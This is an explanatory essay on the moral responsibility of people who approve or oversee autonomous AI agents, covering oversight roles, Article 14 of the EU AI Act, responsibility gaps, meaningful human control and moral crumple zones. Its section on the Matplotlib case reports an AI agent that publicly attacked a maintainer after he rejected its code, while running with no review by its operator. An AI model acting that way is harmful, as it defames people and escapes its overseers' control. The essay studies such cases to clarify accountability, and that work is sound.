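# Moral responsibility of people who approve or supervise autonomous agents

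## Approving and supervising autonomous agents, and what it means to be responsible

An autonomous agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by planning several steps and carrying them out with tools such as databases and email accounts, without needing a new instruction each time. Organisations that run such agents usually involve a person, such as a clerk who approves the agent's actions or a manager who wrote its rules beforehand. When the agent does harm, people tend to look first to that person, as the human most closely involved.

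Philosophers disagree about whether a person who approves an autonomous agent's actions is responsible for them. Some hold her responsible for whatever she could have stopped. Others think she takes blame that belongs to the people who designed her job, or that she owes an explanation even when she did nothing wrong. The company as a whole might also be responsible, as a group agent with its own goals and actions, and she may or may not share in that responsibility. Part of the dispute is about facts, such as how often approvers catch a bad request, but much of it arises because people use "responsible" to mean at least five different things.

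The word "autonomous" also has two meanings. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, point out that engineers use it for a system that operates without a prompt at each step, while Kantian moral philosophers use it for the capacity to give oneself moral law. They argue that no current AI system has this capacity. An agent that edits files or sends payments is autonomous in the engineers' sense.

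### Approving, watching and setting the rules

A human in the loop must approve a system's action before it happens. For example, an agent might prepare a payment or a change to a file, then wait for her approval. A human on the loop watches a system act and can step in, but the action goes ahead if she does nothing, even if she was just looking at another screen. If harm follows, the approver agreed to the action, whereas the watcher failed to stop it.

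In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) defend another arrangement, in which a person sets the rules before the agent starts. Their example is the head of a research group whose agent sorts her correspondence, drafts routine replies, books meetings and turns down minor requests, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approves every item, she loses the time she hoped to save. If she only reviews the pattern afterwards, a confidential result may already have reached a journalist. So she writes down beforehand what the agent may and may not do and when it must stop and ask her, and later she reads the logs and corrects the rules. Because she is again a human in the loop when the agent stops to ask, Baum and colleagues treat advance rules as an addition to live oversight, not a replacement for it.

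Thomas Sheridan, who studied how people supervise automated machinery, described a supervisor who plans the task, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns for next time. An employee who only approves requests does just the monitoring and intervening. Someone else did the planning and teaching, and she may never hear what anyone learned. Monitoring is also the hardest part to do well for long, because attention drifts and odd events start to look familiar.

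A person can hold any of these posts in name only. A nominal supervisor formally approves or oversees but lacks the time, information or power to change the outcome. A job title doesn't show whether a supervisor is nominal, since one approver may have an hour to decide, good documentation and a manager who welcomes refusals, while another with the same title and the same approve button has none of these.

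A human supervisor may catch an autonomous agent's errors, and also reassures the public. In *Killer Robots*, a paper on autonomous weapons, Sparrow (2007) describes contacting the manager of a US Army project to build a partly robotic force. The manager was quick to insist that a human operator would approve any decision to use lethal force. Sparrow mentions avoiding a likely public outcry as one motive for such a rule. Legislators have now added another reason for having a human supervisor.

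### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a law of 2024, makes human oversight compulsory for the systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the official consolidated text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people who do the overseeing must be in a position to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly;
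- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it, or decide not to use the system at all;
- halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers may waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

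Most of the list is about giving the overseer the knowledge and power that a nominal supervisor lacks, but it notably omits time. The article requires only that overseers' abilities be "appropriate and proportionate", and it sets no minimum time per decision. Its demands fall on the companies that build and deploy the system, and it doesn't say what the overseer herself owes if she approves something terrible.

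These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The lawmakers said they moved the dates because technical standards and national authorities were running late. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were due to start, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

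The Omnibus left the wording of Article 14 unchanged, but it instructs the Commission to specify where the Act's requirements, including human oversight, may be set aside for products whose own safety law protects people equally well. Systems already on the market when the new dates arrive are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. So at the end of 2026 Article 14 does not yet bind anyone, and many agents that need a person's approval will never fall under it because their use is not on the high-risk lists.

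### Five senses of "responsible"

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* separates several senses with a single example.

The chapter, published in 2025 in a Cambridge handbook, describes a scientist carrying a glass tube of poison through a laboratory. A fly gets into her eye, she stumbles, the tube breaks and several colleagues die.

She is causally responsible, whatever anyone thinks of her conduct, because her stumble helped cause the deaths. To be blameworthy, she would have to be a fitting target of resentment or blame for a wrong, and she isn't, because she was careful and had a fly in her eye. If she instead belonged to a terrorist group and dropped the tube on purpose, she would be blameworthy as well as causally responsible.

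She also has duties that come with her role even before anything goes wrong, which may include sealing the room and checking the tubes for cracks. If she skipped the check and a cracked tube leaked, she would be open to blame even though she wished no one harm. But the colleagues may have died even though she made every check, in which case she did her duty.

Answerability means owing others an explanation or justification of what happened. Matthias (2004) begins *The responsibility gap* by distinguishing this sense of responsibility, in which a person should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs, from another, in which she rightly attracts reactions such as resentment and praise. The families may reasonably ask the scientist why she was carrying poison by hand. Her answer might clear her completely, but they could still feel that she owed it to them.

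Finally, liability means owing compensation or bearing a penalty, with or without fault. The laboratory's owner may have to pay the families even though the owner was miles away and broke no rule. Matthias notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society often spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. Liability rules are a matter of legal choice, and those for AI in Europe remain limited. Medsker and Virmani note that the EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive.

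In the version with the fly, the scientist caused the deaths and perhaps has to explain them. She did what her role required and deserves no blame, and someone else pays the compensation. "The approver is responsible" could therefore be a claim about causation, explanation, duty, blame or compensation, and evidence for one of these claims is not by itself evidence for the others.

### Control and knowledge

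Most of the philosophical argument is about blame, and most philosophers accept two conditions for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes each as necessary and the two together as sufficient. The control condition requires that a person could have influenced what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives one standard version, that she could have acted otherwise. The knowledge condition requires that she knew, or should have known, what was at stake. A person can be causally responsible without meeting either condition, and the law can hold her liable without either.

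Whether a person should have known something depends on her role. A driver who runs a red light, for example, cannot excuse herself by saying she had never heard of the rule, because knowing it is part of a driver's duty. What a person should have known presumably also depends on whether anyone gave her the means to know it.

Philosophers usually treat control and knowledge as separate conditions, though some count knowledge as part of control. An approver's position illustrates why, since someone who can reject any request but cannot tell which ones are dangerous has very little control over the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists freedom to choose as a separate requirement, because people generally excuse those who acted under coercion. This requirement matters for an employee who would lose her job if she refused too often.

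The same entry describes the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. One operator testified that she had grown used to the machine's many cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She tended to ignore them, so she did not know that the machine was set to overdose a patient. Her role arguably required her to read the messages, but experience had taught her that reading them was pointless. The knowledge condition alone does not settle which of these facts should count for more in judging her responsibility.

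### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued that learning machines produce harms for which nobody can justly be blamed. He begins with ordinary devices, where responsibility goes to whoever had control. An operator learns from the manual what the device will do, and by using it accordingly she accepts responsibility for the results. If a candle burns normally and the house catches fire, the person who was using it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is.

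A machine that learns while in use upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a lot of money is lost. The lift had been adjusting its own settings to the building's traffic, and its manufacturer could not have predicted this particular failure. Better programming could not have ruled out such failures either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Neither the maker nor the operator had enough control to deserve blame. If someone still seems to deserve blame, there is a responsibility gap.

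*Responsibility gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) defines a gap more generally, as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories allow us to assign and how much robust intuitions suggest. On that definition, a gap might show that the theories are too strict, or that the intuitions are wrong because there is no culprit. A true gap, where nobody is responsible, also differs from the problem of many hands, where several people are responsible and it is hard to work out how much each one is. For example, when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987 and nearly 200 people died, a crew member had left the doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the designers had also made mistakes.

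Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) later divided his responsibility gap into four, concerning culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. The division matters for supervisors because somebody might owe an explanation for a harm even when nobody is to blame for it.

Matthias dismissed in a footnote the idea that a human checker could close the responsibility gap. He argued that a machine that diagnoses lung cancer is meant for places with no senior pathologist, and that nobody would need the machine if every machine could have its own expert. He added that a person cannot supervise a machine that has better information than she does or works too fast for her. Twenty-two years later, his view looks half right. Organisations do appoint people to supervise their machines, which he did not expect, but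 they can do so under the conditions in which he thought supervision could not work.

Sparrow applied the problem to war. He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing malfunctioned, and the machine had reasons for what it did. He then argued by elimination about who should stand trial.

1. The programmer? If the makers warned that the system might attack the wrong targets, those who chose to deploy it took on the risk. And the more the system learns for itself, the less its choices are the programmer's. Blaming the programmer would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
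2. The commander? An officer who fires artillery is responsible for shells that land wide, and an unpredictable weapon may look similar. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them, and the officer would be punished for decisions outside his or her control.
3. The machine? Holding it responsible makes sense only if punishing it makes sense, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer that could move us to sympathy or remorse. Sparrow thought that no machine in existence or in prospect came close.

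Sparrow therefore holds that no one can be responsible for the deaths these autonomous weapons cause. Since he also holds that a just war requires someone who can be responsible for each death, he concludes that using them would be wrong. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy to escape their commanders' control but not enough to bear responsibility themselves.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses the same comparison to argue against him. If an officer arms a child and the child kills civilians, most people would hold the officer responsible. The chapter adds the case of a driver who knows he has epilepsy, drives anyway, and injures a cyclist during a seizure. He could not control the car when it crashed, but he had knowingly taken the risk. By the same reasoning, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon is responsible for the kinds of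 accident that anyone could foresee. A responsibility gap remains possible only where the harm was unforeseeable or another condition for responsibility is not met.

This reply is strong for commanders but fits approvers less well. The driver chose to set off and the commander chose to deploy, but an approver usually arrives after her employer has started the system. She made other choices, such as taking the job and clicking the button, and extending the argument to her requires showing that one of those is enough.

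The phrase "really chooses" is another weak point in Sparrow's second step. Medsker and Virmani argue that when an agent deletes a live database, humans defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its deployment. Sparrow took no position on how autonomous the weapons of his day were, and thought them comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray.

Sparrow granted that human approval would avoid the problem in the short to medium term. He expected this not to last, because combat was becoming too fast for human decisions and because an enemy can attack the radio link to the operator. He also saw a difficulty even while the human has the last word. A fighter pilot may decide to fire based on icons that a computer has sorted into friend and foe. Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if an icon is wrong.

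### Mara and the clinic's records

The pilot's problem can also arise in office work, where no weapons are involved. Mara, an invented character, works for a company that looks after databases for other organisations. An agent proposes changes to the databases, and each change needs her approval, which makes her a human in the loop. She receives 1,200 requests in an eight-hour shift, which gives her 24 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. Spending ten minutes on one doubtful request would use up the time for 25. One of the requests she approves deletes a clinic's patient records.

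Several facts about Mara's case are unknown, and how much each one matters depends on one's view of her responsibility. The request may have named the records plainly or shown only a line of code. Mara may have been free to hold back anything that worried her, or she may have had a quota to meet. Other people set the pace of her work and gave the agent permission to delete records.

She approved the agent's request, and the agent then deleted the clinic's records. Did her approval cause the loss in any sense that matters, if anyone else in her job would probably have approved it too? She could have rejected the request, but did that give her control over the records, or only the ability to press a button? If she didn't know what the request would do, should she have known, and did her role require her to understand each change or only to keep the queue moving? The clinic's patients may resent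 her, demand an explanation from her, or want her to bear some of the cost, and she might deserve one of these without deserving the others. If the company is at fault, does she share any of that fault because she agreed to the work, was paid for it, or because the agent could not act without her?

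## The view that a supervisor is responsible for what she could have stopped

Mara's case may not need a new theory. She could have rejected the request, and she approved it. Pharmacists, bank clerks and building inspectors also sign for things that other people have prepared, and when one of them approves something harmful, people ask what she knew, what she should have known and whether she could have refused. On this view, we can settle Mara's case by asking the same questions. The fact that a machine prepared the request may change the answers, but it makes no difference in principle.

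An advantage of the view is that nobody has to blame a machine or decide whether a company has a mind. It also treats approvers as people who make real decisions, which is supposedly why companies employ them. And it is more flexible than it sounds, because an approver's accusers can argue that she approved knowingly, that she approved negligently, or that her mistake traces back to an earlier choice, perhaps one made weeks before the harm.

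### Knowing and negligent approval

Suppose the request stated plainly that it would delete the clinic's patient records, and Mara understood this but approved it. She then met both the control and knowledge conditions, so she is to blame unless she has a defence. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, list the possible defences. She would have a justification if a stronger duty required the deletion, for example because a court had ordered it. She would have an excuse if her circumstances impaired her decision, for example through coercion or ignorance that was not her fault. Young children are exempt from blame because they cannot yet respond properly to moral reasons, but this exemption does not apply to Mara.

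Few approvers knowingly allow a disaster, so most of the argument is about negligence. In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) distinguishes two kinds. In the first, people knowingly take less than reasonable care, as Mara would if she approved the last hundred requests unread to go home early. In the second, they fail to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed.

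UK negligence law is similar. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), it requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty and a resulting loss, and the duty extends only to foreseeable harm. This makes negligence law hard to apply to someone who uses an AI agent, since the agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt. The paper predicts that negligence claims will become more relevant as the dangers of agents become common knowledge.

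An approver is easier to accuse of negligence than such a user, because she sees the action before it happens. She doesn't have to predict what the agent will do, only to understand what it proposes. If Mara's screen read "delete all patient records", she needed about three seconds to see the problem. If it showed a line of code that referred to the records by a number, she might have needed ten minutes. A careful person would hold back a request that she didn't understand. But suppose one request in twenty is that obscure, which makes 60 a day. Investigating them at ten minutes each would take ten hours, and her shift is eight. She could instead reject all 60 without investigating them, if her employer allowed it. If she could do neither, she may have done as well as anyone could at the moment she clicked, and her accusers would have to find fault with something she did earlier.

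### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

A drunk driver, like the driver who knew he had epilepsy, is to blame for a crash he could no longer prevent, because he chose to drink knowing he would drive home. Philosophers call this tracing. A person who lacks control or knowledge at the time of the harm can still be to blame for it if the lack was her own fault. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) quote the philosopher Manuel Vargas's remark that nearly everyone in the debate about free will relies on tracing.

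Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also describe a version of this view for people who work with automated systems. Modern airliners carry collision-avoidance systems, which pilots can override but normally defer to when there are only seconds to react. In earlier work, van den Hoven argued that a pilot must check beforehand whether his working environment will let him do what he ought to do. If he skips the check and is then locked into a system that prevents him from avoiding a collision, his responsibility traces back to the skipped check. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this duty to anyone in or on the loop.

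Should Mara have checked whether anyone could do her job properly? She may not have known about the 1,200 requests when she accepted the post, but she knew after a week. If she kept approving requests she couldn't read, she had in effect chosen that as her method of deciding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin for the outcome.

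This argument has limits. A pilot has to trust engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed, that person may be responsible instead. Designers also have a duty to make the operator's check possible. And the earlier choice must have been free and informed. The drunk driver could have taken a taxi, but Mara's alternative may have been to lose her income, and if she had left, someone else would have had the same 24 seconds at the same screen.

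She could probably have told her manager in writing, without much trouble, that the workload was impossible. If she did, it is hard to see what earlier fault remains. If she kept quiet for months, she is at fault for that, although staying silent about a workload seems a much smaller wrong than destroying a clinic's records.

### Meaningful human control

All these arguments depend on Mara having had control at some point, and it is not obvious what having control requires. Richard Moyes, of the campaign group Article 36, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" when he called on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. The phrase caught on quickly, but five years later policy-makers and engineers still had no detailed account of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to provide one. They begin by arguing that being in the loop is not enough, since a person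 may be there only to press a button when a light comes on. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* makes the same point about people who supervise systems that work much faster and at a much larger scale than they can.

This account builds on the philosophers John Fischer and Martin Ravizza's theory that a person controls an action if the process that led to it could respond to reasons and was her own. Someone whose agoraphobia keeps her indoors while a neighbour needs rescuing fails the first requirement, and someone who acts because she was brainwashed fails the second. Control depends on the process that actually led to the action, so Mara isn't excused by the fact that any other approver would have let the deletion through, though that fact may be evidence that she wasn't careless.

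Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine and the people around it as a single decision-making process and set two conditions for meaningful human control over it.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts, so that its behaviour would be different if those reasons or facts were different. One example of failure is an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

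To apply the test to Mara, suppose that two deletion requests look the same on her screen, but in one case the clinic has closed and wants its records erased, and in the other its patients are still in treatment. If the agent proposes both deletions and Mara approves both, her approval doesn't track the reason that matters. A second approver would help only if he could see a difference between the two cases. However, the reasons a system tracks need not be the operator's. A designer could make the system pass the test without Mara by writing a rule that blocks the deletion of any active clinic's records.

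The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. She must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly blame her for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give an example in which nobody meets both requirements, and they conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap. In the example, the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders will take responsibility for using it, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

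Mara's company could easily end up the same way. Its engineers may know how the agent tends to go wrong and count on Mara to catch its errors, while she knows that people will blame her but not which errors to look for. The company could satisfy the tracing condition by teaching her about the agent's typical errors, or by making one engineer responsible for the agent's permissions. Neither step would give her more time. On this account, a supervisor who could have clicked "reject" may still have lacked the kind of control that blame requires.

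### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks agree that such systems lack control but deny that this ever leaves a gap in responsibility. By a responsibility gap they mean a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, although no human being can be blamed. They argue that this is incoherent:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
2. Nobody can have a reason to do what cannot be done.
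3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone.

This argument deals quickly with a long debate, but it works only against Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's own strict definition of a responsibility gap. It doesn't rule out Da Silva's looser kind of gap, a mismatch between what theories allow and what people's intuitions suggest. They acknowledge that there are other useful conceptions.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are more persuasive when they explain why people believe in responsibility gaps. Sometimes people wrongly assume that an accident must be someone's fault. At other times someone is indirectly to blame, but people haven't looked far enough from the scene. Sparrow had observed that a human who bombed surrendering soldiers would face a war crimes charge. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that a machine that can't respond to moral reasons is more like a young child than an adult soldier,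 and nobody thinks there is a responsibility gap when a young child does harm.

They think the real problem is a control gap, which exists when an agent's actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. Such an agent exposes others to an unacceptable risk, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. The duty to close the gap falls on those they call enablers, such as designers, manufacturers, managers and regulators, who are distinct from the operators doing the daily work. In one of their examples, the safety officers of an industrial plant fail to put crucial safety measures in place and a machine injures a worker. The operators contributed to the accident but are excused because the safety measures were not their job, while the safety officers are indirectly to blame.

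They say much the same about managers who put operators under too much pressure, which comes close to describing Mara. If nobody could have checked 1,200 requests a day, she has an excuse, and the people who set the pace and let the agent delete records are to blame. They could have closed the gap by removing that permission or by keeping backups. All this is still ordinary individual responsibility, but it falls on people other than the approver. (Whether she takes the blame anyway is a separate complaint.)

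### Supervised collaboration and delegation

Another way to find the responsible person is to ask whose project the machine is working on. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues that self-driving cars and military robots do not act independently, because they pursue goals that people set, under rules that people wrote, while someone who can stop them watches. He compares this to a child who rakes leaves because a parent told her to. Even if the child does most of the work, she and the parent are doing it together. In another example, an adult and a child rob a bank. The child holds the gun, but the adult is responsible because he started the robbery, supervises it and would step in if necessary.

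If a machine is like the child, someone must be like the adult, and it is not always the person nearest to the machine. When a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck in 2016, killing the man in the car, the company stated that its customer was "always in control and responsible". Earlier that year, Google had accepted some responsibility when one of its self-driving cars hit a bus. Nyholm thinks either answer can be right, depending on who was supervising the car and how. He suggests several questions for finding out, and in Mara's case the answers might be as follows.

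| Question | Mara's case |
|---|---|
| Who supervises the machine? | Mara, one request at a time, and her managers overall |
| Who can start it, take over or stop it? | Managers can start it or shut it down, and Mara can stop single actions |
| Whose preferences does it follow? | The company's and the developer's |
| Who is best placed to observe it? | Mara sees every request briefly, and engineers can study the logs |
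| Who understands roughly how it works? | Probably the engineers |

Mara appears in two or three of the answers, always with others. She is not much like the bank robber, who planned the crime and could have called it off. Nyholm says the hardest question is which of the people involved is most responsible, and he doesn't try to settle it.

Porter treats the use of an autonomous system as delegation, in which a person hands over decisions that a person would otherwise have made, much as a manager asks an assistant to arrange a meeting. The person who delegates starts the task, lets the system take her place and authorises it to act. She gives up control of the details, but the results count morally as hers, as if she had acted personally. Porter calls this the principal-proxy tracing principle and applies it at three levels. When a self-driving car hits a child, the harm is attributable to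 the owner who told it where to go, the regulators who approved it and the engineers who set its limits, though this does not settle whether any of them is blameworthy.

The principle fits Mara badly. The agent doesn't take her place, since a database administrator would otherwise have made the changes, and she didn't set it to work. She authorises individual actions, whereas the regulators in Porter's example approve a whole system. Her managers delegated the work to the agent and made her approval one of their precautions.

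### Extending the will and offloading it

If approving single actions gives people so little control, perhaps they should exercise control earlier. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that a person can control a weapon that nobody is watching if she set suitable limits before launching it. His examples include an anti-tank weapon that can't tell a tank from a bulldozer. A responsible commander keeps it away from farms and building sites, or uses it only at night when farmers are indoors. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people write the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the machine carries them out, and thinks control depends on the policy loop.

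For this reason Wood rejects the tracking condition. His counterexample is a smart thermostat that keeps him comfortable in his office. One day he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition may fall ill. The thermostat failed to track an important moral reason, but Wood insists that it was under his control and that he forgot his colleague. If he is right, poor tracking can be a sign that someone used her control badly rather than that she had none. That would make it harder for Mara's managers to plead that the agent was out of control.

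Wood calls a system will-extending if it carries out what a competent user has decided, within limits she understands, and will-offloading if it makes the decision for her. His main example of will-offloading is software that recommends military targets. A human still approves each strike, but she sees the recommendation first, it influences all her later thinking, and she may come to trust the software more than herself. Wood writes that such people become "cogs in a machine, meat-robots pressing buttons". A human who approves each action can therefore have less control than someone who sets careful limits and then leaves the system to run.

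Mara's agent looks like a will-offloading system, because it proposes every change and she has 24 seconds to disagree. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests adding deliberate friction to approval so that people don't drift into accepting everything, but that takes time she doesn't have. It might be better to let her write her own rules, such as one that stops any deletion of medical records until a second person has looked at it.

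Wood probably goes too far when he says that a person who defers to a machine stops acting as an agent. Deferring can be a choice, and by the reasoning about the coin toss, a person who has time to think but prefers not to may be to blame for deferring. His defence of unattended systems assumes that users know their system well and act in good faith, and it excludes systems that keep learning after launch.

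### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

A case from February 2026 shows what can happen when someone launches an agent without such limits. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. An agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to its code that might make it slightly faster. According to Willison (2026), the change was clearly AI-generated, and Shambaugh rejected it. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the post, in which the agent accused him of "gatekeeping" and of rejecting the code because an AI had written it.

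The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment, as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reported. Shambaugh published the operator's statement on his site, The Shamblog, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported a maintainer's comment, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported complaints about its behavior, the operator told it to act more professionally. The operator left it running for six days after the attack.

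The agent also had a personality file that described it as a "scientific programming God". Its instructions were to have strong opinions, not to stand down and not to be an asshole, and it was invited to update the file as it learned who it was. Shambaugh found nothing in the file that resembled the usual tricks for getting round a model's safety training.

He put the odds that the agent wrote the post on its own at 75%, that the operator directed or approved it at 20%, and that there was no agent, only a human pretending to be one, at 5%. These are the victim's estimates, and nobody could check the operator's story. The operator's fault depends on which is true:

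- If the operator ordered the post or saw it coming and let it happen, this was knowing approval.
- If the agent acted alone on combative instructions that the operator had written, the operator was probably negligent. Shambaugh considers the attack a predictable result of such instructions, even if nobody intended it.
- If the agent had rewritten its own instructions, the fault traces back to launching an agent that could do so and telling it not to ask.

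The operator is easier to blame than Mara on any of these accounts, including the two in which the operator never approved the post. Mara agreed to the deletion itself, but she had 24 seconds to decide, and someone else had set up the agent. The operator chose the agent's task, had no quota to meet, and could read its blog or shut the agent down at any time. Once the complaints arrived, the operator could no longer claim not to know what the agent might do, so leaving it running was a new and informed choice.

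### Wrongs that nobody could foresee

The hardest cases for this view are those in which nobody could have foreseen the harm. Suppose the request to Mara claimed to remove duplicate entries, and its code seemed to do that. The records vanished because two databases interacted in a way no one had observed before. An expert with a day to review the request would have approved it. Mara, however, had been approving requests unread for weeks. Is she to blame for the loss because of her earlier carelessness?

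A supervisor who approves an agent's action without reading it carefully seems not to be to blame for the resulting harm if careful reading would have changed nothing. Similarly, a drunk driver who is hit from behind while waiting at a red light is to blame for driving drunk, but not for the crash. In the usual drunk-driving case, we can trace blame for the crash back to the decision to drink because everyone knows what drink does to drivers. If nobody could have foreseen a harm at any point, there is no suitable earlier fault to trace it to.

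Many harms that seem unforeseeable are surprising only in their details. The operator of MJ Rathbun could not have known that the agent would attack Shambaugh, but anyone might have guessed that a combative agent that published without review would eventually insult somebody. Nyholm notes that a person who uses equipment she knows to be dangerous and unpredictable is responsible for the harm it does, and can't use its unpredictability as an excuse.

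Mara's managers are in a similar position. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful and Mara catches nine out of ten of those. With 1,200 requests a day, she will let a harmful one through about once every eight shifts. Whoever designed the queue could have worked that out without knowing which clinic would suffer, and so could Mara if she had the figures.

For harms that are unforeseeable even in kind, Porter offers a stricter answer. The harm is still attributable to those who delegated, and they are also to blame for it unless they took proper care, weighed the risks fairly and had a purpose good enough to justify imposing them. Diagnosing illness might be good enough, but Porter doubts that a trip to the supermarket in a self-driving car is, even if the owner was not negligent. This could make nearly every user of an autonomous machine blameworthy when something goes wrong. That is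 especially odd if the car drives more safely than its owner, because she would be to blame even though she chose the safer way to travel. Blame would also depend heavily on luck, since most owners with equally trivial errands never hit anyone. Porter replies that the unlucky owners are to blame for more things but are no more blameworthy than the rest.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give a simpler reply: a sober, careful driver who has an accident because the sun was in her eyes is not to blame, however terrible the result, and it is not a problem that nobody is. If every person behind an agent took reasonable care and kept the risk acceptable, the loss of the records was the same kind of accident. This is the better answer about blame. It implies that some serious harms are nobody's fault, but people already accept that about accidents that don't involve autonomous agents. The clinic's patients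 might still be owed an explanation or compensation, but that would need a different argument.

A harm that nobody could have foreseen the first time is foreseeable once it has been reported. Anyone who now launches an agent with MJ Rathbun's instructions and tells it not to ask therefore has much less of an excuse than the original operator did.

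## The view that a nominal supervisor takes blame that belongs elsewhere

Mara may get the blame even if her workload means she doesn't deserve it. When the clinic asks what happened, the company's records will show that the agent proposed the deletion and Mara approved it, but probably not who decided that 24 seconds was long enough. Critics of nominal supervision think it is common for an organisation to give someone little control over a machine and then let her take the blame for what it does.

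### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator. Elish thinks this can happen by accident or by design.

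One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Two days earlier a worker had left other valves closed after a test, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also could not read the cooling water level directly, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor's core melted.

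Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish agrees that the operators' actions led to the accident and made it worse. But they made bad decisions because they had bad information, for which other people were responsible. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble but had kept the reactor running. They had also told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money. A presidential commission described these wider problems, yet wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

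### From the design of the job to the news report

Elish's other main example, the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, illustrates how a crumple zone forms, starting long before the accident.

1. Designers automate most of the work and keep a person for emergencies. The two junior pilots on Flight 447 had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbuses, where pilots mainly monitor. Skills fade when people rarely use them.
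2. The rules leave responsibility where it was. US regulations have for decades made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying a computer does.
3. Regulators certify the autopilot separately from the pilot. It counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over.
4. The emergency comes. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. At extreme angles the computer rejected its own readings and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.
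5. Someone explains the accident. French investigators listed the sensors, the cockpit's feedback, training and the crew's responses, but American news outlets concentrated on the crew. CNN left until the second half of its story that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

Since the autopilot had done everything its certification required, the pilots were the only part of the system that could officially have failed.

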